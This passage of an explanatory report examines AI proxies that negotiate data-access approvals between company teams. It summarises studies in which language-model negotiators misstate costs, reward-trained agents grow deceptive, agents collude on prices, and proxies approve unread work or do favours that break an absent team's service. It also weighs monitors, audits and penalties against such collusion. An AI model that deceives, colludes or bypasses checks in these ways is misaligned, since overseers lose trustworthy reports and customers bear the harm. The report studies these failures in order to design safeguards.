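(2/3)*v* + 1/12 ≥ (2/3)*c* + 1/4, or *v* − *c* ≥ 1/4.

The two sides therefore reach a deal only if the records are worth at least $2,500 more than they cost to prepare. If the records are worth $6,000 and cost $4,500, the analysts offer $4,833 and the support team asks for $5,500. The offer is below the asking price, so there is no deal and the company misses out on a $1,500 gain.

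To find the average loss, let *d* = *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *d* for positive values. If every worthwhile deal went ahead, the average gain per request would be the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The procedure completes only the deals where *d* is at least 1/4, so its average gain is the same integral from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. The company therefore gets $1,406 per request out of a possible $1,667, or about 84%. The procedure misses 44% of worthwhile deals, but those deals have the smallest gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other voluntary procedure produces a larger average gain in this example.

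Requiring only one side to be honest would be unfair to that side. If the analysts offered their true value while the support team kept inflating its price, the analysts would make more deals but earn a quarter less on average, for any *v* from 0.25 to about 0.92. So a team has a reason to let its proxy bluff, even if everyone on the team would prefer that the whole company be honest.

### Which conditions a company can change

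Unlike a market, an employer can often check *c* from time sheets, which show roughly how long earlier extractions took, and can set the charge at that cost. The analysts then accept whenever *v* is higher, and neither side has a reason to bluff. The value of a study is harder to check, but this rule doesn't require the company to know it.

The company can also require a team to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe earlier rules, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that make honesty worthwhile and secure every good deal without a subsidy. Under those rules, a team may expect to lose by taking part. The company can reasonably ask the support team to accept that risk, since that team will be the requester on another day, but it can't ask the same of the privacy reviewer, because a reviewer who must accept an expected loss no longer has a veto.

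Finally, the company can subsidise agreements. It charges the analysts whatever cost the support team reports, and pays the support team whatever value the analysts report. Neither team's report changes its own price, so neither gains by misreporting. The company pays the difference, *v* − *c*, on every deal, which averages 1/6 per request, or $1,667. That is the smallest subsidy that works in this example, and it equals the whole expected gain. The subsidy is more practical here than between strangers because the money stays inside the company, but team budgets become a less accurate record of what the teams spent.

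Other conditions fail with less predictable results. Two teams in one company often know something about each other's workload, so their figures are not independent. A textbook chapter on the *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* reports that the result depends on how information is distributed, and that a continuous quantity, such as a number of months, can also overturn it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) describes payments as central to most deals of this kind, such as mergers and labour contracts, but many internal approvals involve no payment.

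A fixed charge is simpler than any of these rules. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) explains that the impossibility disappears for a single item at a fixed price, if the aim is only to secure the deals both sides would accept at that price. It returns when the sides negotiate over several units or several kinds of goods. A standard charge for a standard 12-month extract therefore leaves little room for bluffing, but the problem can return if the teams also choose the number of months.

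The theorem also counts only what the two sides gain, and leaves out the customers whom the privacy reviewer protects.

### How honestly models bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran a version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game with up to six rounds and a written message with each price. Each of five models bargained against a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The researchers set price limits that always made a deal worthwhile. In some trials, one agent knew both limits and the other knew only its own.

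GPT-5.2, one of the five models, also judged the informed agents' honesty, scoring it from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. The five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when only one side was informed. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score overall. As a seller in one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, it twice misstated its costs and named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. A second judge model found more outright lies but ranked the experiments by honesty in nearly the same order.

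The misleading messages did not win better prices. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 captured 70% of the available gain. The uninformed agents opened with tough offers, which went past the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials. The informed agents conceded more, perhaps because they could see a deal was possible. A company might therefore lose little by forbidding bluffs, at least with models like these. However, the researchers did not test honest agents against dishonest ones.

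Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its own gains. After training, it won better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although it was not directly rewarded for deception. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. When trained agents bargained with each other, they made fewer deals and together lost up to 14% of the available gain. A company that tunes its proxies to win better terms for their teams could get the same result.

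The experiment used one-off sales between strangers, whereas colleagues' proxies will negotiate with each other repeatedly. In the only human check of the honesty scores, one of the researchers rated 20 trials. The direction of the training result is more reliable than the exact scores because it also held for goods at much higher prices.

### How people instruct an agent to cheat

A proxy's honesty also depends on its principal, and some people ask an agent to be dishonest when they would not be dishonest themselves. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When people instead set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit, fewer than one in five chose full honesty. Those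 who had to write explicit rules for the machine cheated less than those who set a goal. Language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Task-specific warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

Much like the people who set a goal, a manager who tells a proxy to "get as much data as you can" never has to ask for a lie. Dishonesty is harder to overlook if the mandate requires the manager to write down and sign the facts the proxy will state.

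Mell, Lucas, Jonathan Gratch and colleagues found in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2020) that people's past negotiations also influenced which deceptive tactics they would endorse for an agent. A team whose request has just been harshly refused may be more willing to let its proxy bluff the next time. None of these experiments involved an employer who could read the instructions afterwards, and that possibility would probably restrain some people.

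### Comparing the remedies

Checking claims works best when the company already records the relevant facts, such as past refusals, staff hours and the systems that will receive the data. Software can look these up before the privacy reviewer sees the request. It cannot detect a plan that nobody has written down, so the reviewer still needs to ask direct questions, such as "What other data will you combine with this?" A false answer is easier to prove later than an omission.

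Bluffs usually leave no evidence, but a proxy's mandate may contain some. If the mandate lists 12 months as the team's minimum and the proxy told the reviewer it needed 18, an auditor can compare the two. Few human negotiators write down their real limit in advance. Teams may learn to overstate their minimum in the mandate too, but then the proxy will reject or query deals the team would have gladly accepted.

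Penalties work only if the company catches enough lies. Let *g* be what a successful lie gains, *q* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty. Lying stops paying when:

*F* > *g*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Suppose that a lie saves one day of work, as hiding the customer archive did. If the company checks half of all requests and always catches a lie it checks, the penalty must exceed one day of work to deter lying. If it checks one request in ten, the penalty must exceed nine days. A proxy has no salary to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the team, which may then be penalized for an honest mistake. The company could start with a mild penalty that also suits honest mistakes, such as requiring a person to confirm the team's next ten requests.

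Making proxies negotiate through fixed forms removes persuasive language but doesn't stop them from entering false numbers. Chatterjee and Samuelson's game has no messages, and both sides still bluff. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages between their trained agents, the trained buyer lost nearly all its price advantage, so that advantage had depended on language. The trained seller kept its higher prices but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. Banning discussion also removes useful information. In Yao and colleagues' game, pairs with strongly conflicting goals achieved 63.2% of the best joint result when they could talk and 18.0% when they couldn't. A form with the right fields would lose less information than a ban on discussion, but it should also have space for reasons that don't fit any field.

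A neutral mediator can help when teams withhold facts for fear that the other side will exploit them. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) tested an information fiduciary, a third party that hears both sides' secrets and must not use or reveal them to either side's disadvantage. The 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, GPT-4.1 took the fiduciary role after the pair had agreed. It interviewed each person privately and proposed a replacement agreement, which took effect only if both accepted.

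Both people accepted the replacement in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in pairs without the mediator. The proposals kept the original price in 73 pairs and mostly added terms on payment, timing and the transfer of the domain.

The timing explains why people might confide in such a mediator. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could use it to hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely mention the deadline. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2020 experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers knew which project location a buyer preferred. Winning suppliers recommended that location 94% of the time after an auction, compared with 42% for bidders beforehand.

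In the analytics case, the two teams might first agree on delivery of 15 months of records in six weeks. The support team could then tell the mediator about its product launch, and the analysts could say that they need the latest six months first. The mediator might propose delivering those six months in three weeks and the rest after the launch. The revised agreement should also need the privacy reviewer's approval, because a change that suits both teams could still alter what happens to customers' data.

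This design does not correct the original bluff. If the analysts exaggerated their needs to get 15 months, the mediator starts from 15. Bringing in the mediator earlier would not solve that, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof also applies to negotiations with a mediator, a limit Forethought accepts for its own design. Teams that negotiate every quarter have another reason to withhold information, because a fact that is safe to reveal after this deal may help the other side in the next one.

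Acceptance is also limited evidence that the new terms were better for the participants, because they saw no score showing whether this was so. The pairs without a mediator had no comparable interview, so some of the extra satisfaction among mediated pairs may come from the attention. Earlier software that suggested improvements after a deal did much worse on a stricter measure. In one study that Yang and Nyarko describe, only 21 of the 163 pairs whose agreement could have been better for both improved it. That software relied on preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, while the new mediator asked about them afterwards.

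| Remedy | Works best against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against records | Lies about costs, past refusals and recipients | Omitted plans and private limits |
| Penalties | Lies that a check can expose | Mistakes that look like lies, and bluffs with no evidence |
| Fixed forms | Misleading language | False numbers, and reasons that fit no field |
| A fixed charge | Bluffs about the price of a standard request | Bluffs about how much to ask for |
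| A mediator after the agreement | Facts withheld for fear of losing ground | Bluffs that influenced the first agreement |

For the analytics request, a fixed charge would suit the budget owner, and a mediator could help the support team with delivery dates. The privacy reviewer needs checked facts and signed answers, because no payment or better timetable makes up for a false statement about where customers' data will go. All of these remedies work better when each side has a reason to expose the other's false statements. The proxies lose that reason if they both gain from deceiving the reviewer together.

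## Preventing collusion between proxies

Suppose the company scores both proxies on how many requests they close. The analysts' proxy and the support team's proxy then both earn credit when the support team consents, and neither gains anything from refusing a bad request. Quick agreement between them could mean any of four things.

| What is happening | Example |
|---|---|
| Useful cooperation | The analysts accept later delivery, and the support team prepares cleaner records in return |
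| Over-agreeableness | The support team's proxy consents to almost everything and gets nothing back |
| Tacit collusion | Each proxy has learned that an easy consent today brings an easy consent next month, though neither has mentioned it |
| Agreed collusion | One proxy offers to pass the next request if the other passes this one |

Collusion is cooperation between proxies that benefits them or their principals at the expense of the organisation the approval protects. An over-agreeable proxy can do just as much damage without colluding, since it would consent as readily to a team it would never deal with again. The two problems need different remedies, because cutting the ties between proxies won't make an over-agreeable one refuse requests it should reject.

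### A trade that pleases both teams

The analytics team also owns a set of scores that estimate how likely each customer is to leave. The support team wants to use them to decide whose call to answer first, and it needs the analysts' consent because they know where the scores go wrong. Suppose both teams let their proxies sign. In May the support team's proxy consents to release customers' written complaints without the usual check for medical details. In June the analysts' proxy consents to the support team's use of the scores, although the scores are unreliable for recent customers.

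Both teams got what they wanted within minutes, and both managers are pleased. But some customers' illnesses are now in the analysts' files, and some new customers wait longer on the phone because of a wrong score. The privacy reviewer also signed the May request assuming that the support team had checked the complaints. If each consent is worth 10 points to the team that asked for it and does 15 points of harm to customers, each team gains 10 points while customers lose 30 in total.

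Other trades between the same teams are harmless. Suppose the support team spends two days speeding up a delivery, which saves the analysts three days. In return, the analysts spend one day on a staffing forecast that saves the support team four. Neither team would do its favour for nothing, but together the favours save each team two days without harming anyone else. A team can reasonably trade its own time or budget, but it should not trade a check it carries out on somebody else's behalf.

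### Tirole's model of the supervisor

The standard economic account of such deals comes from *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper whose model was published in 1986. It describes a hierarchy of principal, supervisor and agent. Tirole's principal hires the other two, so in an approval it corresponds to the company, not to a team that a proxy represents. The supervisor corresponds to the approver and the agent to the requester.

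In Tirole's example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. A production engineer inspects a sample and reports to the owner, who can't observe the quality directly. If the worker can't secretly reward the engineer, the owner can get an honest report cheaply by paying the engineer the same wage whatever the report contains, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie. The owner then bases the worker's pay on the report.

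Now suppose the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The worker earns more when the engineer reports few faulty pieces, and the two can share the gain. The engineer therefore always under-reports faults, so the owner learns nothing and would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is this extreme because the owner never observes anything related to quality. If customers' returns gave some indication of quality, the owner could tie the engineer's pay to the returns.

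Tirole expected most of these hidden rewards to be non-monetary, and returned favours are an obvious example. As evidence that such coalitions exist, the paper cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of two French public organisations, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and managers struggled to get information from them.

A small calculation shows what the company is up against. Suppose that a bad approval is worth 100 to the requester's side, and that returned favours pass 60 of that to the approver's side. The company pays the approver's side 10 for each justified refusal, so consenting is still worth 50 more than refusing. If the company detects 5% of such deals, a penalty *F* deters them only if:

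0.05*F* > 60 − 10, or *F* > 1,000.

The penalty has to be ten times what the bad approval was worth. If detection also cancels the favours, the required penalty falls only to 940. The requester's side still keeps 40, so it could offer more. If it passed on the full 100, the penalty would have to exceed 1,800. Better detection helps much more. At a detection rate of 25%, a penalty of 200 outweighs favours worth 60.

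The company could instead raise the reward for a justified refusal to 60. But it would then pay 60 every time, and the two sides could arrange for the requester to submit bad requests and share the money.

A supervisor can also collude by agreeing not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to distinguish this from agreeing to file a false report. A proxy that consents without opening the attachments can truthfully report that it saw nothing wrong, so the company needs to know what the proxy checked as well as what it concluded.

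### What a penalty can mean for a model

A company can attach a penalty to the text a proxy reads, to the training of its model or to the team it represents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested the easiest of these to apply, a lower score stated in the text. Pairs of agents played a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed. In each episode, both agents inspect a piece of code and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after reading the other's complete log. The log is far too long to send in the messages, so the rules require both agents to reject. But the work is usually good, and agents score 10 points for each verdict that matches its true quality, so they score more by breaking the rule.

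Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where each agent had twice accepted the other's unverified work, and then resumed each history under several conditions.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten points lost for each unverified acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
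| The same loss, with a message explaining the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memories wiped and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often both agents accepted. The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, but it was only as large as the reward for a correct verdict. A larger penalty might have had more effect. The agents' records of their own past decisions seem to have sustained the habit after the reward that started it was gone.

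This is a weaker form of collusion than a trade of favours, because the agents faced a rule that nobody could follow. When Cahyono let the agents see the complete logs and planted faulty work, the same agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. A company whose proxies waive a check should therefore first find out whether they can perform it.

Training had a much larger effect than the penalties in the text. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used the same game to show why a reward for correct outcomes teaches agents to approve unread work. If the work is good with probability *p*, blind acceptance earns 10*p* points on average and rejection earns 10(1 − *p*), so accepting pays more whenever *p* is above one half. An extra penalty for accepting bad work can reverse this, but only if it is large. If a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses a point, the extra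 penalty *λ* has to exceed:

(4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

*λ* must be above 11 when 87% of the work is good, as in the game, and above 36 when 95% is good. Most requests inside a company are probably good too, and the more reliable the requesters are, the more a proxy scored on outcomes gains by approving everything.

Luo and colleagues tied rewards to evidence instead. Without the log, an agent lost a point for accepting and nothing for rejecting, whether or not the work was good. With the log, it gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. After fewer than 200 training interactions, joint acceptance by Qwen3.6-27B agents fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. Their success on their own tasks did not detectably change, and they accepted work as often as before when the log arrived. A trained agent also kept rejecting when paired with an untrained agent that accepted everything.

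A company that can't retrain the model has to apply the penalty elsewhere. If a manager told the proxy to keep other teams happy and then benefited from the favours, the penalty should fall on that manager's team, perhaps by taking away its right to let a proxy sign. If the same model waives checks for several teams under neutral instructions, penalising the teams won't help, and the company should take the problem to the supplier or change models.

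### Collusion that nobody asked for

Collusion doesn't require a manager to intend it. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market and kept updating their estimates of how profitable each price was in each situation. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs couldn't communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, yet their prices typically settled well above the competitive level and somewhat below a monopolist's. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this.

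In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms, in 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two prompts. In both prompts, they told the agents to seek high long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. Prices rose above the competitive level with both prompts, and rose further with the one that repeated the profit goal than with the one that included a reminder that lower prices win sales. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. A later version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

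Refusing another team's request, like cutting prices, may provoke retaliation. A proxy told to protect a good long-term relationship with another team might therefore avoid refusals, just as these pricing agents avoided price wars. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes the closest market parallel to favour trading, in which agents that sold several products divided up the market. Two teams would be doing something similar if each got its way on the requests it cared about most.

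*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between sellers weaken collusion. The researchers ran each combination ten times with versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that value future profit | 22% |
| One that values future profit, one that wants only immediate profit | 10% |
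| Two, but one can't see the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three that value future profit | 36% |
| Five that value future profit | 3% |

The differences mattered less with GPT-5-mini. Two agents that valued future profit priced 57% above the competitive level, and hiding one side's past prices only reduced the markup to 42%.

Proxies for two teams in one company would share some of these conditions: they deal with each other repeatedly, each can see how the other behaved, and their principals care about the future. But a seller sees its profit after every round, whereas a proxy may wait months for its next request and may never learn how much a refusal hurt its team. Sellers can also raise prices by a few cents at a time, while a proxy can usually only consent or refuse. The market results make tacit collusion between proxies plausible, but they don't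 show how common it would be.

### The nearest test to an approval

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a test in which two agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. Each may edit its own files but needs a reviewer's approval to change the other's. After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer becomes unavailable for the next ten. One agent is then stuck unless the other, which owns the file, makes the change as a favour. On some tasks, the obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent team, although a safe alternative always exists.

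Although the agents had no shared reward and nobody told them to help each other, at least one favour occurred in 58.8% of the 400 runs across four models. Of the favours on tasks with a harmful option, 43.7% damaged the absent team's service. That share varied widely by model; in the condition with harmless warm-up tasks, it was 75.2% for Gemini-3.7-Flash and zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The absent team was in much the same position as the customers in the complaints example.

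Choudhury and colleagues then tried several rules on GPT-6-Luna, which did favours on 86% of tasks by default. When they told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, the agents stopped asking each other, but owners saw the requests in the shared channel and still did favours on 61% of tasks. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, but requesters could rarely finish without the other agent's change. For approvals, this suggests that a company should put its limits on the proxy that gives consent, and name a substitute for an absent reviewer so that useful work doesn't stop.

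Feedback made agents' favours less harmful. On a set of tasks that all had a harmful option, agents did favours on 77.5% of tasks without feedback and on 87% when they learned which earlier edit had broken the absent team's service. The share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 20.7%. A company could give proxies similar feedback when a consent later turns out badly, if somebody can trace the harm back to it.

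None of these experiments directly tests the trade in the complaints example. Choudhury and colleagues fixed the roles within each run, so a helper never needed a favour back, and they measured something closer to over-agreeableness. In Cahyono's game, some pairs of agents explicitly agreed to accept each other's work (5 of Gemini's 15 histories, 4 of DeepSeek's and none of GPT-6-Luna's). But neither agent had to accept the other's work to get its own accepted, because a correct verdict scored the same either way. A direct test would have two proxies send each other a series of requests, some of them bad, and compare their refusals with those of proxies that expect never to meet again. A company could run this test on its own past requests.

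### Safeguards and the trades they block

The most basic safeguard is for the company to score the approver's proxy on whether it gathered the evidence the check requires, for example by searching the complaints for medical details, instead of on closed requests. The company should do this from the start, because Cahyono's agents carried on after their reward had stopped.

Simply telling proxies not to collude takes less effort, but it may overshoot. When Keppo and colleagues told the two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, their prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. Proxies given a similar instruction might refuse even to swap a day's work for a staffing forecast.

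Using different models for the two sides offers less protection than it seems to, even apart from the errors that models share. Keppo and colleagues found almost no benefit from using different sizes of the same model. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five sellers and five buyers traded metal in a market where the competitive price was $90. The average price was $91.44 when all the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, $88.63 when they all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 with a mix of the two, and the margins of error overlapped. Cahyono also replaced one agent in each colluding pair with a fresh agent running on a different model. While the reward continued, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

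Readable records help an auditor find trades that proxies have agreed between themselves. When Agrawal and colleagues had another model read AI sellers' messages and warned the sellers that they were being monitored, the average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. But when the sellers received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, the average price was about $96 with or without the monitor. Monitoring might make just as little difference at a company that reads its proxies' messages while pressing them to close requests.

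An auditor should be able to read all the records, but each proxy should see only the messages about its own request. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the shared channel, favours fell from 86% of tasks to 20%. The records should include past decisions as well as messages, since tacit collusion may leave no evidence in the messages.

The detection rate in the calculation above comes from random audits. If auditors recognise half of the bad trades they look at, the company has to audit 10% of approvals to detect 5% of the trades. With 1,000 approvals a year and two hours per audit, this takes 200 hours a year. Repeated trading is easier to catch, because a pair of proxies that makes 20 such trades has a 64% chance of being detected at least once. Losing the right to let a proxy sign may deter a team more than a fine for each trade would, because it would also prevent all later trades.

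The company can limit favour trading directly by forbidding any consent that depends on another request and by starting a fresh proxy for each request, so that no memory of favours carries over. Tirole similarly argued that long relationships between people help coalitions to form, and that organisations therefore turn to outsiders such as consultants. But a fresh proxy must start with nothing from earlier requests. When Cahyono deleted only the past chat, only the private notes or only the reasons for earlier verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Even after a full reset, the managers themselves can remember past favours.

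A fresh proxy would still need the company's log of past refusals, but not the history of who helped whom.

Tirole expected organisations to respond to coalitions with impersonal rules that leave the middle level little discretion. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent them from colluding with their workers, if the collusion harms the organisation and the parties have different information. A company that restricts its approvers' proxies to following a checklist therefore can't assume it has made collusion less likely.

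| Safeguard | Works best against | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate incentives | Over-agreeableness and tacit collusion | Speed, and some good requests that a stricter proxy refuses |
| Different models on each side | Little, unless the proxies' aims or information also differ | Money for a second supplier and a second set of tests |
| Readable records | Agreed collusion | Auditors' time, and the safety of keeping fewer copies of private data |
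| Random audits | Trades that an auditor can recognise | 200 hours a year in the example |
| Limits on linking requests | Favour trading | Useful swaps, and what a proxy has learned about the other team |

The last of these would block the swap of faster delivery for a staffing forecast, which saved the two teams a total of four days. The company could allow an exception when both sides declare the link, each team offers only its own time or budget, and a person outside both teams approves the whole package. That person would have refused the trade of complaints for scores, because both teams were giving away checks that protected customers.

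## Placing the human decision where a refusal still counts

A person who reviews a linked package can stop the trade of complaints for scores only if the package arrives before the support team sends the complaints. Similarly, every human approval protects customers only if the approver knows enough to refuse and decides while a refusal can still change something.

### Four places for the decision

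| Place | What the person can still change | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | Anything the limits cover, for all later requests | None for each request | The limits miss a case or go out of date |
| Answering questions during the talks | The term in question, while other terms are still open | One wait for each question | The proxy doesn't ask |
| Signing the finished package | Often only yes or no | One wait at the end | The proxies have already chosen the terms |
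| Overriding within a set time | Whatever nobody has acted on yet | None, unless the company holds the package until the time is up | Nobody reads the notice, or the harm is done |

Nobody has to attend to limits set beforehand during the negotiation if software outside the model enforces them, as the code guard in SovereignNegotiation-Bench did. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose such a policy engine for the company SuperAgentX AI. Its rules can permit an action and attach a duty to it, such as getting a person's approval first. A privacy reviewer could use such a rule to send any request for customers' own words to a person.

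However, people may not know which limits are in force. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that a large technology company gave to more than 20 teams over five months. Each team had its own copy, which read the team's chats and documents and could file bugs, schedule meetings or message people unprompted. The agent was supposed to start private conversations only with people who had agreed to them and were on a list the team controlled. But one user complained that nobody on the team had agreed to such messages. Another asked the agent to respond less often and it agreed, but the user couldn't tell where in its memory the change was recorded. An approver should be able to look up the current limits in one place, without relying on what the proxy says they are.

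The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams and deliberately included both enthusiasts and critics. The agent didn't negotiate approvals, so the study shows ways an agent can disrupt people's decisions, but not how often it would do so in an approval process.

The difference between asking for input and asking for approval is easy to miss. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a report on the economics of AI. An agent that consults its user might ask what the report should achieve, while one that only seeks approval picks a format, such as casual bullet points, and asks the user to confirm it. Similarly, an agent might ask a privacy reviewer "What would make this study acceptable?" or "Do you approve six months with names removed?" The first question takes longer to answer, but it gives the reviewer a say in the terms.

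Overriding an agent depends on being able to undo what it did. When the agent that Qadri and colleagues studied made a chain of mistaken edits in a shared document, the software gave people no easy way to isolate or reverse them. At the highest level of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, the user's only control is an emergency off-switch, which stops the agent but doesn't undo what it has already done.

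### How the drafter can choose the outcome

Whoever drafts the package has the advantage that Tsebelis described, even if the reviewer must sign the finished version. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* that this advantage grows when a refusal would leave the approver worse off. In their model, an official who knows what local voters want proposes the largest public budget they will accept. If they reject it, a fallback budget fixed by law takes effect. Voters who would prefer modest spending still accept a large budget if the fallback is worse for them.

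Suppose the analysts want recordings of customers' phone calls. The privacy reviewer wants to release three months of recordings, which is enough to find out why callers give up, and thinks each month above or below three is equally bad. If the reviewer refuses a proposal, the analysts get nothing, which the reviewer considers as bad as releasing six months. If the analysts' proxy knows this, it can propose six months and the reviewer will accept, assuming the reviewer approves a proposal that is no worse than refusing. The proxy has then chosen the outcome even though the reviewer has a veto, and the analysts get twice as many months of recordings as the reviewer wanted to release.

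In general, if the reviewer prefers *p* months and refusal leaves the analysts with a smaller number, *r*, the most that the proxy can get is:

*m* = *p* + (*p* − *r*) = 2*p* − *r*.

| Months the analysts keep if the reviewer refuses | Most the proxy can get |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |

The analysts therefore end up with more when a refusal would leave them with less. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing this in Oregon, where school districts could raise a certain amount without a vote. That amount depended on the district's spending in 1916, so in many districts it was close to zero. Their model implies that voters in those districts would approve larger budgets than voters elsewhere, other things being equal, but they didn't carry out the test. They also warned that a plan before Congress to review federal programmes from a zero base could strengthen the agencies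 it was meant to restrain, because legislators would not let an important programme's budget fall to zero.

A company can use the same result to protect its reviewer. If a standing rule gave the analysts two months of recordings whatever the reviewer decided, their proxy could get no more than four months. The reviewer could no longer refuse the first two months, but the final figure would be closer to the three the reviewer wanted.

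The proxy's advantage depends on the reviewer wanting some of what it offers. A reviewer who wants no recordings will refuse any offer. One who thinks each extra month is twice as bad as each missing month will accept at most four and a half months. Romer and Rosenthal also modelled majority votes, in which the official has to work out whose vote is decisive. The proxy's task is easier because there is only one reviewer.

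### Amending, asking for alternatives and keeping quiet

If the reviewer can amend the package, the proxy loses most of its advantage, because the reviewer can change six months to three and sign. If the analysts would drop the project for anything less than four months, the reviewer can still settle on four, which is closer to three than zero is. The analysts should have to consent to the change, because the reviewer may not know which recordings the study needs.

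Asking for alternatives works better if the reviewer names them, for example by asking what the analysts could learn from three months. If the proxy chooses them, it could offer six, nine and twelve months, and six would still be the reviewer's best option. Requiring every request to include an option for half the amount doesn't solve this, since the proxy could ask for twelve months so that half would be six.

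The reviewer could also hide the preferred figure. Suppose the proxy knows only that the figure is equally likely to be anywhere from one month to five, so the most the reviewer would accept is anywhere from two to ten. An offer of *x* months then succeeds with probability (10 − *x*)/8. To get the most months on average, the proxy maximises:

*x* × (10 − *x*)/8.

Its best offer is five months. The reviewer who prefers three accepts, so secrecy has reduced the release by only one month. But offers of five months fail three times in eight. A reviewer who prefers two months, for example, would refuse five, and the analysts would get nothing, although both sides would have been better off with three.

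Secrecy also works poorly against repeated requests. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to a sequence of elections. The analysts' proxy could similarly start at ten months and come down until the reviewer signs, unless the reviewer expects this and holds out. The proxy might also infer the reviewer's preferred figure from past decisions. A form with an editable number of months would probably protect the reviewer better than secrecy, and it would block fewer useful requests.

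These remedies take some of the reviewer's time. Romer and Rosenthal acknowledged that letting one party control the agenda seems to minimise the effort of reaching a decision. For a small request that the company can easily reverse, a yes-or-no offer may be good enough.

### When work has already begun

Even a minor proposal can be awkward to refuse. The agent that Qadri and colleagues studied sometimes mistook a lively discussion for a disagreement and suggested a meeting. The two colleagues then had to turn down a meeting with each other that neither had wanted. It would be harder still to reject a package that three teams had spent a week preparing.

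Suppose the support team has already extracted the recordings by the time the privacy reviewer sees the request. Refusal would now waste a week of colleagues' work, which the reviewer considers as bad as a figure two months away from the preferred one. Refusing is then as bad as a figure five months away, so the reviewer would accept up to eight months instead of six. The analysts' proxy gains two months if work starts early, even if nobody meant to pressure the reviewer. The company can avoid this by forbidding extraction before the reviewer signs. Small preparations that are useful whatever the reviewer decides, such as checking which months have recordings, can go ahead.

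*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) analyses a similar problem, in which a superior can intervene only after a subordinate has started work. The superior stops the work only if the benefit is greater than the cost of reversing it. If cancelling a contract for storing the recordings costs $5,000, the budget owner would cancel a contract that wasted $20,000 but let one that wasted $4,000 stand. The budget owner would have refused both before anyone signed. An override is therefore reasonable for spending only if the company can tolerate small mistakes.

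### Who in effect decides

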